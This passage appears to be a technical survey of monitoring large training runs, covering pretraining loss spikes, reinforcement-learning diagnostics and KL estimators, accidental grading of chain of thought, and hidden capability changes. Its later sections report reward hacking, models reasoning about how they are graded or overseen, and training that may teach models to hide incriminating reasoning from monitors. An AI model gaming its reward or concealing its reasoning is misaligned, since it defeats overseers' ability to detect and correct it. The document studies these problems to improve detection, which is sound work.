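Bai and colleagues trace many spikes to the slow response of Adam's second moment, *v*. When gradients shrink, *v* falls, and Adam's effective steps grow until they pass the stability limit. The parameters then begin to overshoot, and the gradients grow again. But *v* keeps falling until the squared gradient exceeds it, so the steps keep growing during the overshoot. Once *v* catches up, the steps shrink and the loss recovers.

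They show this on a loss with a single parameter. The setting β₂ controls how slowly the influence of old gradients on *v* fades. With β₂ = 0.99, training crossed the stability limit at step 782, but *v* kept shrinking until step 845. Over those 63 steps, √v fell by about 0.5% per step, which made the effective step size 37% larger. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, *v* responded immediately, and the loss only oscillated.

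Lowering β₂ also reduced spikes in a language model with 187 million parameters, but it doesn't always prevent them. The K2 flagship used β₂ = 0.95 and still had 267 episodes in phase 1.

The preconditioned sharpness and the curvature along the current gradient, with the same scaling for Adam, were both described earlier, and either could trigger an alarm when it exceeds the stability limit. In a small network whose training had seven spikes, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded the limit at ten steps, so at least three of the alarms were false. The spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the limit.

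The curvature along the gradient is the more accurate measure, but it gives less warning than the sharpness. In another small network, the sharpness crossed the limit at step 179, five steps before the spike. The curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, when the spike came, so it gave almost no warning.

The curvature along the gradient was too noisy when Bai and colleagues trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on small batches. They replaced each reading with the smallest of the readings from the previous, current and next steps. This version matched all seven spikes in the run, but it can't raise an alarm until after the next step. For the 187-million-parameter model, they show only one of several spikes in detail, so the match there could be a favorable example. Each reading of the curvature along the gradient needs one Hessian-vector product, which is far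 less computation than full power iteration but too much for every step of a large run.

In the same 187-million-parameter run, the gradient norms of some layers became unusually small before the spike, which suggests a warning signal that takes much less compute. This fits the explanation, since small gradients let *v* decay. The K2 test would probably have missed such a drop, because it used the global norm, which depends mostly on the layers with the largest gradients. Nobody has yet counted how often a layer's gradient shrinks without a spike following.

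### Drifting output logits and slow divergence

A third explanation concerns the last layer, which produces the output logits. For each token, the gradients of the logits add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent updates to this layer don't change the average logit. Adam divides each gradient by a different √v, so the scaled values may no longer add up to zero. Suppose three entries have gradients of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1. If √v is 0.5 for the first two and 0.05 for the third, which belongs to a rare token, the scaled values are 1.2, −1.0 and −2.0. They add up to −1.8, so the average logit drifts.

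Such a drift matters only because of rounding. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, show that rounding errors can eventually ruin a run. They trained models with 28 million parameters at a very high learning rate of 0.1, on 28 times the usual number of tokens for that size. Runs that stored the last layer in BF16 failed first. Runs that kept an FP32 copy but computed in BF16 failed later, and runs that used FP32 throughout the last layer remained stable for all five seeds.

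A "time-bomb" spike is a failure in which the run looks healthy for most of training and then gets steadily worse without recovering. In a model with 404 million parameters, the loss of a failing run was almost identical to that of a healthy one for most of training. Because this kind of divergence is slow, the spike score could easily miss it.

At each reading, the software measures the rounding error by recalculating the logits in FP32 from the same activations and taking the root-mean-square difference between the two results. This error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. It stayed low with each of three remedies: penalizing large logits, subtracting the average output vector after each update, and using SGD with momentum instead of Adam for the last layer. The size of the logits is a worse alarm because it also grew in the stable FP32 runs.

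Chen and colleagues also studied fast spikes that recover. In a model with 162 million parameters, the spikes coincided with sharp swings in the average output logit, and a run that differed only in its random seed had neither. The experiments don't show that the swings come before the spikes. In five pairs of runs, fast spikes mostly disappeared when the team added learned scale factors, which many current models have, to the normalization layers.

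| Indicator | Tested on | Warning time | Evidence on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global gradient norm | 375B model | At most 10 steps | Odds per standard deviation, from two long phases |
| Spectral Alignment | 12-layer GPT-2 and 0.5B Qwen2.5 | About 4,300 and 570 steps | One stable run for each; no rate |
| Preconditioned sharpness | Small networks | 5 steps in one example | At least 3 of 10 in one run |
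| Curvature along the gradient | Small networks, 10M and 187M models | Little or none | All 7 spikes matched in the 10M model; no rate |
| Swings in the average output logit | 162M model | None shown | One matched run without spikes; no rate |
| Rounding error in output logits | 28M models | Before failure; no figure given | Low in stable runs; no rate |

The long warning times all come from small models that researchers deliberately made unstable, and they are for failures from which the run didn't recover. The K2 test mostly covers brief spikes in an ordinary large run. It may be that only lasting failures can be detected well in advance.

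An engineer can test any of these indicators on old logs, provided the logs include the discarded branches. They should choose the threshold using the first half of the run and test it on the second, because a threshold chosen after seeing the spikes will look good on those spikes. They should also compare the result with chance, since an alarm that is on 5% of the time will precede about 5% of spikes even if it is worthless.

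### Skipping the batch that triggered the spike

Chen and colleagues found that automatically skipping the batch on which a spike began only delayed the problem. Whenever a batch's loss was more than seven standard deviations above the average of the last 1,000 steps, their software skipped the batch and returned the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier, but new spikes soon followed.

They also found that a few tokens had losses above 100 during a fast spike. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100, the average rises by 0.2, slightly more than the rise in the flagship's one-step example. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well.

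The worst prediction came when the model had to complete "Command" to "Commandery" and instead put nearly all its probability on an unrelated ending, for a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss to 12.7. The text was ordinary, so examples like it would be hard to filter out in advance.

The K2 runs provide similar evidence at a larger scale. The 3.7B and 36B models were trained on the same batches at every step and with the same peak learning rate, but the 3.7B model's accepted trajectory has 225 spike episodes and the 36B model's has 30. The data alone therefore doesn't determine how often a run spikes. The two models differ in both architecture and size, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

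Older reports seem to contradict the finding about skipping. Bai and colleagues cite Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model, as a case where returning to an earlier checkpoint and skipping the data around the spike helped. But according to Chen and colleagues, the PaLM team also found that the same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint. Going back may therefore have helped more than skipping. This would also explain why going back one or two steps failed in the small models, while going back 3,500 steps got the K2 flagship past step 199,540. A sensible response to a recurring spike is to try going back further before skipping any data.

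### Whether spikes harm the model

Whether an alarm should trigger a rollback depends on how much damage the spike does. Bai and colleagues distinguish four types of spike in transformer training: neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic. They consider telling these types apart precisely an open problem, so an alarm that fires at the start of a spike can't yet show which type has begun.

Catastrophic spikes are clearly harmful because the loss doesn't recover. *K2-Horizon* provides some indirect evidence that brief spikes do little harm. The accepted trajectories of its 3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B models each contained between 30 and 403 spike episodes. When the team divided each model's loss by its final level, the four curves were nearly the same throughout training. If spikes regularly set learning back by thousands of steps, the 7B curve should differ from the others. But dividing by the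 final loss forces the curves to meet at the end, so this comparison can't show whether the spikes left the 7B model with a permanently higher loss.

Engineers usually stop a spiking branch early and discard it, which limits what we can learn by comparing it with the replay that didn't spike. The branch that spiked at step 84,114 still had an elevated loss when it ended, so nobody knows whether it would have caught up with its replay. A direct test would let some spiking branches continue for several thousand steps and compare them with replays on the same data. The comparison should include benchmarks as well as the loss, because a model's abilities can change without a visible change in the training loss.

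## Reading the logs of reinforcement learning runs

In pretraining, the loss measures how well the model predicts its training text. Reinforcement learning has no comparable curve, because the model writes the text itself and the loss hardly reflects progress. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, shows why. The model answers each prompt several times, and the software converts the reward R of each response into an advantage:

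A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that group of responses. The update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, then μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero. If all responses have equal weight, the loss is therefore zero at the first update after sampling, even though its gradient isn't, so engineers rely on other quantities.

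### Five basic curves

The mean reward is the average over all responses in a step. It depends on which prompts are in the batch and on filtering. Many runs drop groups whose responses all earned the same reward, because every advantage in them is zero. Suppose the model always solves 60 of 100 prompts, never solves 10, and solves the other 30 half the time. The mean reward is 0.75 before filtering and 0.50 after it. The filtered reward can stay near 0.5 while the model improves, so the log should contain the unfiltered value.

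The reward spread is the standard deviation within each group, averaged over groups. Computing it over the whole batch instead can hide a serious problem. If half the groups are entirely right and half entirely wrong, the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5, but no group has any spread and the model learns nothing. Logging the share of groups with zero spread also helps.

Policy entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, averaged over positions. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.056. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it raises the probability of responses that already succeed. If entropy falls too far, the responses in a group become nearly identical, and so do their rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that stopped improving after its entropy fell from 0.188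 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Rewarding the model for high entropy pushed entropy too high, and its output became incoherent.

Response length is the average number of tokens per response. If the run has a length limit, the log should also include the share of responses that reach it, since the average can level off just because more responses hit the limit.

The KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, measures how far training has changed the token probabilities. It is the average of log(p/q) over tokens that the current model samples, where p is the current model's probability for the token and q is the reference model's. The logged value needs a label showing whether it is per token or per response, since 0.01 per token adds up to 20 over a 2,000-token response.

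| Quantity | Healthy course | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Rises, then levels off | Sudden or lasting fall | Harder prompts |
| Reward spread | Shrinks slowly as the model improves | Near zero while many prompts remain unsolved | The batch happens to contain mostly very easy or very hard prompts |
| Policy entropy | Falls, then levels off | Slides towards zero or rises sharply | The model has become rightly confident, or the prompts have changed |
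| Response length | Changes gradually, along with accuracy | Grows without better answers, or shrinks to a few tokens | Harder prompts need more reasoning; a simpler task needs less |
| KL divergence | Starts at zero and grows slowly | Jumps, or keeps growing while held-out accuracy falls | The model has learned a new answer format |

Rewards within a group can become nearly uniform simply because the model has become good at the task. If it solves a prompt half the time, all 16 responses earn the same reward in only 0.003% of groups, but this rises to 85% if it solves the prompt 99% of the time. Verma reports a 32-billion-parameter maths run in which the logged loss was zero on 70% of steps, but the model kept learning from the other steps.

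To monitor response length, Verma suggests tracking the number of tokens per correct answer. If that number grows while accuracy stays flat, the model is probably padding its answers. One cause is a loss that weights every token equally, which makes a long correct response count for more than a short one.

### Three ways to estimate KL divergence

Calculating the KL divergence exactly requires the probability of every entry in the vocabulary at every position. Most software estimates it from only the sampled tokens, and three formulas are common. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the current model gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and the reference model gives them (0.6, 0.4). The true divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. The ratio r of the reference probability to the current one is 1.2 for the first token and 0.8 for the second.

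| Estimator | First token | Second token | Average | Average gradient if used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 = −log r | −0.182 | 0.223 | 0.0204 | 0 |
| k2 = ½(log r)² | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0208 | −0.1014 |
| k3 = r − 1 − log r | 0.0177 | 0.0231 | 0.0204 | −0.1000 |
| True value | | | 0.0204 | −0.1014 |

The first and third estimators, k1 and k3, are unbiased, meaning their average over many samples equals the true divergence. The second is biased by 1.7% here. The plain log-ratio, k1, is much noisier than k3, and a single sample of it can be negative. Reducing k1's standard error to 10% of the true value would take about 10,000 independent tokens, while k3 would need two. A large training step often has millions of tokens, so the noise in k1 is less of a problem in practice.

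k3 can become a worse estimator than k1 once the model is very confident. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, while the reference gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.685. For the common token, k1 is 0.692, but k3 is only 0.193. The rare token's k3 value of 493 makes up the difference in expectation, but a sample of a few hundred tokens will probably not contain it. A log that uses k3 can therefore understate the divergence when entropy has collapsed. Logging both estimators is easy, and a large gap between them is a reason to examine rare tokens.

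The last column of the table matters when engineers also use the estimate to keep the model close to the reference. In this example, a single parameter θ sets the odds between the tokens, and the gradient is the rate at which the divergence changes with θ. Changing θ affects both each token's log-ratio and how often the model samples it. Differentiating k1 on tokens already sampled captures only the first effect. The result is +0.5 for one token and −0.5 for the other, which averages to zero, so putting k1 directly into the loss adds only noise.

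The biased estimator, k2, has exactly the right average gradient. The average gradient of k3 is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the current model. The error in k3's gradient is small when the two distributions are close. In the example with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, k3's gradient is 72 times too large on average, almost entirely because of the rare token.

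Verma recommends subtracting k1 from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The policy update then multiplies each token's k1 by the gradient of its log probability, which gives the correct −0.1014 on average. Using k3 in the same place would give −0.0014, a penalty 74 times too weak. A log labelled "KL" should therefore include both the formula and whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss.

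### When the sampling and training software disagree

These averages are correct only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution that the training software calculates. If separate software does the sampling, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same parameters.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, measure this training-inference mismatch with a ratio for each token:

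ρ = probability in the training software / probability in the sampling software

They define the mismatch at a step as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.49, ρ is 0.98. If the sampler gives a rare token 0.0010 and the trainer gives it 0.0013, ρ is 1.3. In their experiments, too, ρ varied most for rare tokens.

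To log the mismatch, the sampler saves the log probability of each token it chooses, and the trainer recalculates it before updating any parameters. If the trainer recalculates it after an update, the ratio ρ also includes the effect of that update. Its mean should be close to 1. A clear deviation may mean that the two programs use different temperatures, or that the sampler excludes unlikely tokens and the trainer doesn't.

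When Dong and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on maths problems, its mismatch grew by 88%, from 0.0142 to 0.0266. In a dense 7-billion-parameter model, the mismatch grew by 2% over the same number of updates, from 0.0106 to 0.0108. One plausible cause of the larger increase is that the two programs send some tokens to different experts. The two models also had different training data, though, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap.

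The mismatch grows even though the run copies the new parameters to the sampler at every step. Dong and colleagues argue that small, systematic errors in how much each token counts push the model towards parameters where the programs disagree more. To test this, they took a method that had shown no abnormal growth and changed the weight of tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Increasing the weight by 20% was enough to make the mismatch grow. Random changes to the weights with a standard deviation of 20% did not, which suggests that bias matters more than noise.

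In the original run, reweighting each token by ρ, up to a limit, slowed the growth of the mismatch and the fall in entropy, and improved validation accuracy. These experiments are good evidence that the mismatch is worth logging, but they don't establish that it becomes abnormal before entropy or the gradient norm does. The mismatch grew as entropy fell and performance worsened, and all three could have a common cause. Establishing the order would take several runs that log when each signal first crosses a threshold fixed in advance.

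Higher entropy can raise the mismatch without any new fault, because the model samples more rare tokens, whose ratios vary more. This is a less likely explanation when the mismatch grows while entropy falls, as in the 30-billion-parameter model. New sampling software or a number format with fewer bits can also make the mismatch jump suddenly.

Catching the problem early seems to matter. Dong and colleagues found that returning to earlier checkpoints or changing the data failed to prevent a collapse. For the pretraining spikes in K2-Horizon, by contrast, going back far enough usually helped.

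### Do other curves warn before the reward collapses?

Verma claims that most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The signs are falling entropy, vanishing reward spread, sudden jumps in KL divergence or gradient norm, and, for agents that use tools, more malformed outputs. Suggested starting thresholds include an entropy below 0.10 for about ten steps and a KL divergence above 0.5. The runs in the book, which used one or a few GPUs, support the claim only partly:

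| Run | What happened | What it implies for an early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent without entropy control | Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps | Plenty of time, but the failure was stalled learning, not a sudden reward collapse |
| First coding agent | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens | Too fast for the suggested alarm |
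| Fifth coding agent | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 | A warning 30 steps ahead was impossible |
| Search agent with several rewards | Reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell | The reward never collapsed, so there is no warning time to measure |

If the first coding agent's entropy fell at a constant rate, it crossed 0.10 around step 25. The alarm requires ten low readings, so it would have fired around step 35, after the collapse. Verma's list of failures also includes the fifth coding agent as an example of late collapse after about 80 stable steps, which doesn't fit the run log.

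At least one successful run would probably have set off a false alarm. In a mixture-of-experts run, entropy fell from about 0.1 to about 0.04 while validation accuracy rose. Verma describes this as a narrowing of the router's choices, so the logged quantity may not be next-token entropy. The book warns that low entropy can be a false positive but gives no false-alarm rate. Estimating that rate would require applying the same thresholds to all runs, including healthy ones, and counting every alarm.

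The clearest measured lead times come from the cosine of the angle between consecutive gradients, which is close to 0 when the gradients point in unrelated directions and 1 when they point the same way. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tracked this cosine in asynchronous training, in which the model keeps updating while the sampler still uses older parameters. In runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, the cosine stayed near zero when the sampler used the latest parameters.

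When the sampler was 8 updates behind, the cosine spiked around step 180, and the reward fell around step 220. With a lag of 16 updates, the cosine rose around step 80, and the run collapsed around step 150. These lead times of 40 and 70 steps fit Verma's range. But all three runs with outdated samples collapsed, including one with a lag of 32, so they can't show how often the cosine rises in an asynchronous run that survives.

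A large batch can also raise the cosine between successive gradients. If two batches are independent and the parameters have hardly changed, the expected cosine is about 1/(1 + N/B), where N is the gradient noise scale and B is the batch size. When B equals N, it is about 0.5. A threshold from one run may therefore be useless at another batch size. Logging the cosine also requires keeping the previous gradient, which takes substantial memory in a large model.

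### Why a rising reward doesn't prove success

The logged reward for Verma's search agent stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward was the sum of several components, including correctness, using retrieved evidence, and keeping the number of searches low. The model could improve on the easier components while becoming less accurate. For example, if the contribution from correctness fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and the contribution from the other components rose from 0.20 to 0.35, the total would rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

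Verma fixed this by giving the other rewards only in proportion to correctness. Logging each component separately would reveal the problem, if the correctness score is sound. In another failure from the book, the reward for answer format reached its maximum while accuracy stayed at zero.

A flawed correctness score is harder to detect. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models had become better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and reward functions, including in complex coding tasks. If a programming task checks only ten cases, code that recognizes those ten earns the same reward as code that solves the general problem, so every curve based on that reward will look the same for both.

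Even a correct score can reward the wrong behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of a game level. The coin was always there, so the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. Moving the coin would reveal this, but testing the agent on more levels with the coin in the same place would not.

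Engineers therefore need held-out tests that don't share the reward's weaknesses and have enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. With 500 questions, a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. With 36 questions, the number Verma first used to compare checkpoints, the same fall is only 0.7 times the standard error and could easily be chance.

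A gap between reward and held-out accuracy can also have an innocent explanation, such as a test that formats prompts differently from training. Verma notes that the rate of malformed answers is then high in the test but zero in training.

Reading samples of the model's reasoning can reveal changes that don't show up in the reward curve. OpenAI found that over the course of some reinforcement learning runs, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen. Engineers can use such reasoning to decide which successful responses to examine, though it doesn't prove that a model is cheating. This method works only as long as the written reasoning remains informative.

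### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before their final answer. If the reward depends on this text, training may teach the model to hide incriminating thoughts without changing what it does. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally trained some models with such a reward. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is an outside assessment by Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety.

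In some runs, the graders (language models that score responses) could read the chain of thought of the model in training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training responses. OpenAI found the error by scanning past runs with a system it had built to detect such grading automatically.

The usual curves would probably not have revealed the mistake. OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. A score of how well the reasoning helps a monitor detect misbehavior also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), and OpenAI has since released code for calculating it. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference in the score, but it did not do this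 for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that serious damage was unlikely. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments, all but one of which affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood Research found the experiments convincing for the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds.

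The main disagreement is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected responses, and the grader lowers the reward only then. Training could remove these statements without changing the average reward or the monitoring score. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that training had suppressed such statements or other concerning content. The model's reasoning might still reveal a harmful action as it happened, but researchers would have lost earlier evidence that something was wrong.

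The size of this hypothetical effect depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI didn't publish. Redwood Research multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the correct result is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If training used ten trillion tokens, which is the review's rough guess, that share would be about 150 million tokens rather than 1.5 billion. The correction weakens the argument that even this small share exceeds the training in most published experiments, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

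The comparison of graders also could not rule out a small influence. According to Redwood Research, graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If the two graders without access disagree on 3% of responses, a systematic effect on 1% of responses could go unnoticed. Comparing average scores on the same responses would be more sensitive. With pass-or-fail scores and 3% random disagreement, detecting a shift of 1 percentage point at three standard errors takes about 2,700 responses, and detecting a shift of 0.1 points takes about 270,000.

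Redwood Research also noted that several of OpenAI's reassurances relied on evidence OpenAI hadn't shared, although OpenAI added answers to the most important questions after seeing a draft of the review. A reader who suspects OpenAI of selecting favorable results would still have little reason to be convinced. The review warned against focusing only on accidental grading, since rewards for final answers can influence the reasoning too, and models trained on older models' outputs may inherit their flaws.

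To make such an error easy to find, a log has to include the exact text that each grader read, the response it scored, the grader's version and the resulting reward. Logging a setting such as "hide reasoning: yes" isn't enough, because the code may ignore it. A step with 2,048 responses of up to about 8,000 tokens each, like those of Dong and colleagues, would need roughly 65 megabytes at four bytes per token, plus space for the graders' instructions.

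Software can search each grader's input for passages from the model's reasoning. Some matches will be harmless, because a final answer may repeat a sentence from the reasoning. An engineer can avoid this ambiguity with a known-answer test, which puts a random string only in the reasoning part of a test response and checks whether it appears in the grader's input. Running this test before training and after every change to the grading code would catch a direct leak before it affects many responses.

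Anthropic has made this mistake too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's responses near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that one, but its fix evidently didn't include a check that would have caught the larger error.

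## Finding changes that the average loss does not show

When OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning, the reward curves barely changed, and the pretraining loss can be just as uninformative. It is an average over millions of tokens, so a model can gain or lose a specific ability without a visible change in the curve. If a model learns something that lowers the loss by 2.0 on one token in a thousand, the average falls by 0.002, which is only a sixth of the usual step-to-step fluctuation in the largest K2 run.

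### How sudden changes add up to a smooth curve

Even large changes can disappear in the average if they happen at different times. Suppose a model learns 20 skills, each affecting a twentieth of the text. The loss on each skill falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + exp((t − c)/500)), where t is the training step and c is the midpoint. The midpoints are 1,000 steps apart, from step 500 to step 19,500. The table shows three of the skills and the average of all 20.

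| Step | Midpoint 8,500 | Midpoint 9,500 | Midpoint 10,500 | Average of 20 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 9,000 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 11,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Between steps 9,000 and 10,000, the loss on the second skill falls by 0.46. The average loss falls by 0.05, as it does in all the other rows, so its curve is nearly straight. If all 20 midpoints were at step 9,500, the average would fall as steeply as the loss on each skill, and the drop would be obvious. A smooth average loss curve therefore doesn't show that the model learned each skill gradually.

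Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements like these are common throughout training. To find them, they split the loss both by example and by direction in parameter space.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

The first split is by token. The software records the loss of each token in a fixed set of texts at many checkpoints. If the losses of certain tokens fall at the same time, those tokens may depend on the same skill.

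But one token can depend on several skills. In 257 + 168 = 425, the model gets the tens digit right only if it can add 5 and 6 and carry the 1 from the ones column. If it learns these two skills at different times, the loss on that digit combines both improvements.

The second split tries to separate them. Between two checkpoints, the parameters move by Δθ. The method, called POLCA, breaks this movement into parts along perpendicular directions b. It then estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss of example x:

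(b · ∇L(x)) (b · Δθ) + ½λ(b · Δθ)²

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for that example and λ is the curvature of its loss along b. Suppose there are two directions, the gradient is (−2, 1) and the parameters move by (0.1, 0.1). If we ignore curvature, movement along the first direction lowers the loss by 0.2 and movement along the second raises it by 0.1. The recorded loss falls by only 0.1 because the increase cancels half of the decrease. Adding up these contributions over all checkpoints gives a separate loss curve for each pair of example and direction.

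At regular intervals, the software finds the direction in which the average loss curves most, considering only directions perpendicular to those it has already chosen. The sharpest directions often reflect the harmless bouncing that occurs at high learning rates, so Kangaslahti and colleagues drop every direction along which the average loss rises over the run. For each remaining direction, they also drop the tokens whose loss rises along it. A clustering algorithm then groups the other tokens by the shape of their curves.

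### What the method found in arithmetic and English

The first test used a three-layer model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. This is a good test because the researchers know which skills each output digit requires. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best cluster, 51% of the digits involved a carry, which is close to chance because about half of all tens and hundreds digits do. In POLCA's best cluster, 97% did, compared with 79% for an older method that splits the loss by individual parameters.

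The evidence that these improvements were sudden is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the step where the slope of the curve increases most, and call it hidden if it comes after step 1,000, where the average loss levels off. By this measure, 36% of POLCA's clusters contained a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. But every curve has a step where its slope increases most, even if nothing sudden happens there. For a falling loss, the formula as printed gives the end of a drop rather than its start, so an improvement that began before step 1,000 could count as hidden.

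Only 3% of the clusters from random directions contained a late breakthrough, so the directions of high curvature seem to capture something about late learning. But random directions were nearly as good at finding carries, with a best cluster of 90%.

The second test used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss sometimes fell for nouns that rename the noun before them while it rose for similar nouns in lists, and sometimes the reverse. These opposite movements would partly cancel in an average over both groups. English text, unlike arithmetic, has no list of true skills to check the clusters against, and the researchers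 refined the descriptions by hand.

The full method is not yet practical for large runs because it needs Hessian-vector products to find the directions and frequent checkpoints to follow the curves. In the arithmetic test, the checkpoints were at most 20 steps apart, while the K2 team usually keeps one every 5,000 steps. For a model with 375 billion parameters, storing one direction takes 1.5 terabytes at four bytes per number, so 50 directions would take 75 terabytes. Splitting the loss by example, however, is practical for a model of any size.

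### Sudden grammar learning in BERT

Researchers more often start from an ability they already know about and measure it throughout training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words. They tracked how often its attention linked grammatically connected words, such as an adjective and its noun, and how often the model preferred a correct sentence to a nearly identical one with a grammatical mistake.

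The loss dropped sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The other measurements showed that this drop consisted of two events. The attention pattern appeared first and soon leveled off, and then the grammar test score began to rise quickly. When the researchers penalized the attention pattern during training, grammar scores didn't jump. This suggests that the model needed the pattern to learn grammar, although the penalty may have interfered with other learning too.

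An internal measurement can therefore change before an ability does, but it can't replace a test of that ability. In the same study, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the attention pattern and the abilities of models trained from different random seeds.

A test score can jump even when nothing inside the model has changed suddenly. If an answer is correct only when all ten of its steps are, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 35% to 60%. Chen and colleagues ruled out this explanation by showing that the changes also appeared in continuous measurements.

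*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in the vocabulary of a 3.6-million-parameter model, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, that the loss curve didn't show. Part of the evidence is the number of correctly spelled words, and a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. This makes it harder to rule out that the scoring made a gradual improvement look sudden.

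### Benchmark drops in K2-Horizon

Abilities can also get worse without a visible change in the loss. *K2-Horizon* describes such a case in its 3.7-billion-parameter model during mid-training, the stage after pretraining in which the model trains on more carefully selected data and longer texts. At a checkpoint 20,000 steps into this stage, the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was about 28 percentage points lower than before, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was about 15 points lower. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop. The training loss did not spike when the scores fell.

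The 375-billion-parameter model had similar but smaller drops near the end of mid-training on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and MBPP, a set of programming problems. These scores also recovered by the next checkpoint, again without a noticeable change in the loss. The K2 team gives no cause for any of the drops.

The two drops in the smaller model are too large to be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the standard error of a score is at most 1.4 points, and it is smaller still for MMLU-Pro, which has about nine times as many questions. But a large drop in a score can come from a smaller change in the model. If a maths answer needs ten correct steps, a fall from 90% to 75% means that the error rate per step rose from about 1% to about 3%.

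The model may have changed in a way that had little to do with its knowledge. Mid-training introduces conversations and records of agents using tools, so the model may temporarily have answered in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. It may also have written answers that exceeded the test's length limit. Either change could affect many benchmark answers while hardly changing the average loss over 20 million tokens of training text.

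A faulty evaluation would also explain the pattern. Someone may have used the wrong prompt or token limit, or the software running the model may have failed. The saved copy of the parameters could also have been damaged or converted incorrectly for the test. Training continues from the parameters in memory, not the saved copy, so the loss would stay normal and the next checkpoint would score well. But a badly damaged copy would probably lower every score, and the team mentions no drop in the small model's MBPP score, which appears in the same chart.

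The following checks would help to decide between these explanations.

| Check | Evidence that the model changed | Evidence of a faulty evaluation or saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the test on the same saved parameters | Same low score | Normal score |
| Calculate the loss of the saved parameters on the next training batch | Matches the training log | Higher than in the log |
| Test the checkpoints 250 steps before and after | Low scores there too | Normal scores |
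| Read the original answers | Wrong reasoning or an unusual format | Blank answers, or prompts that differ from those at other checkpoints |

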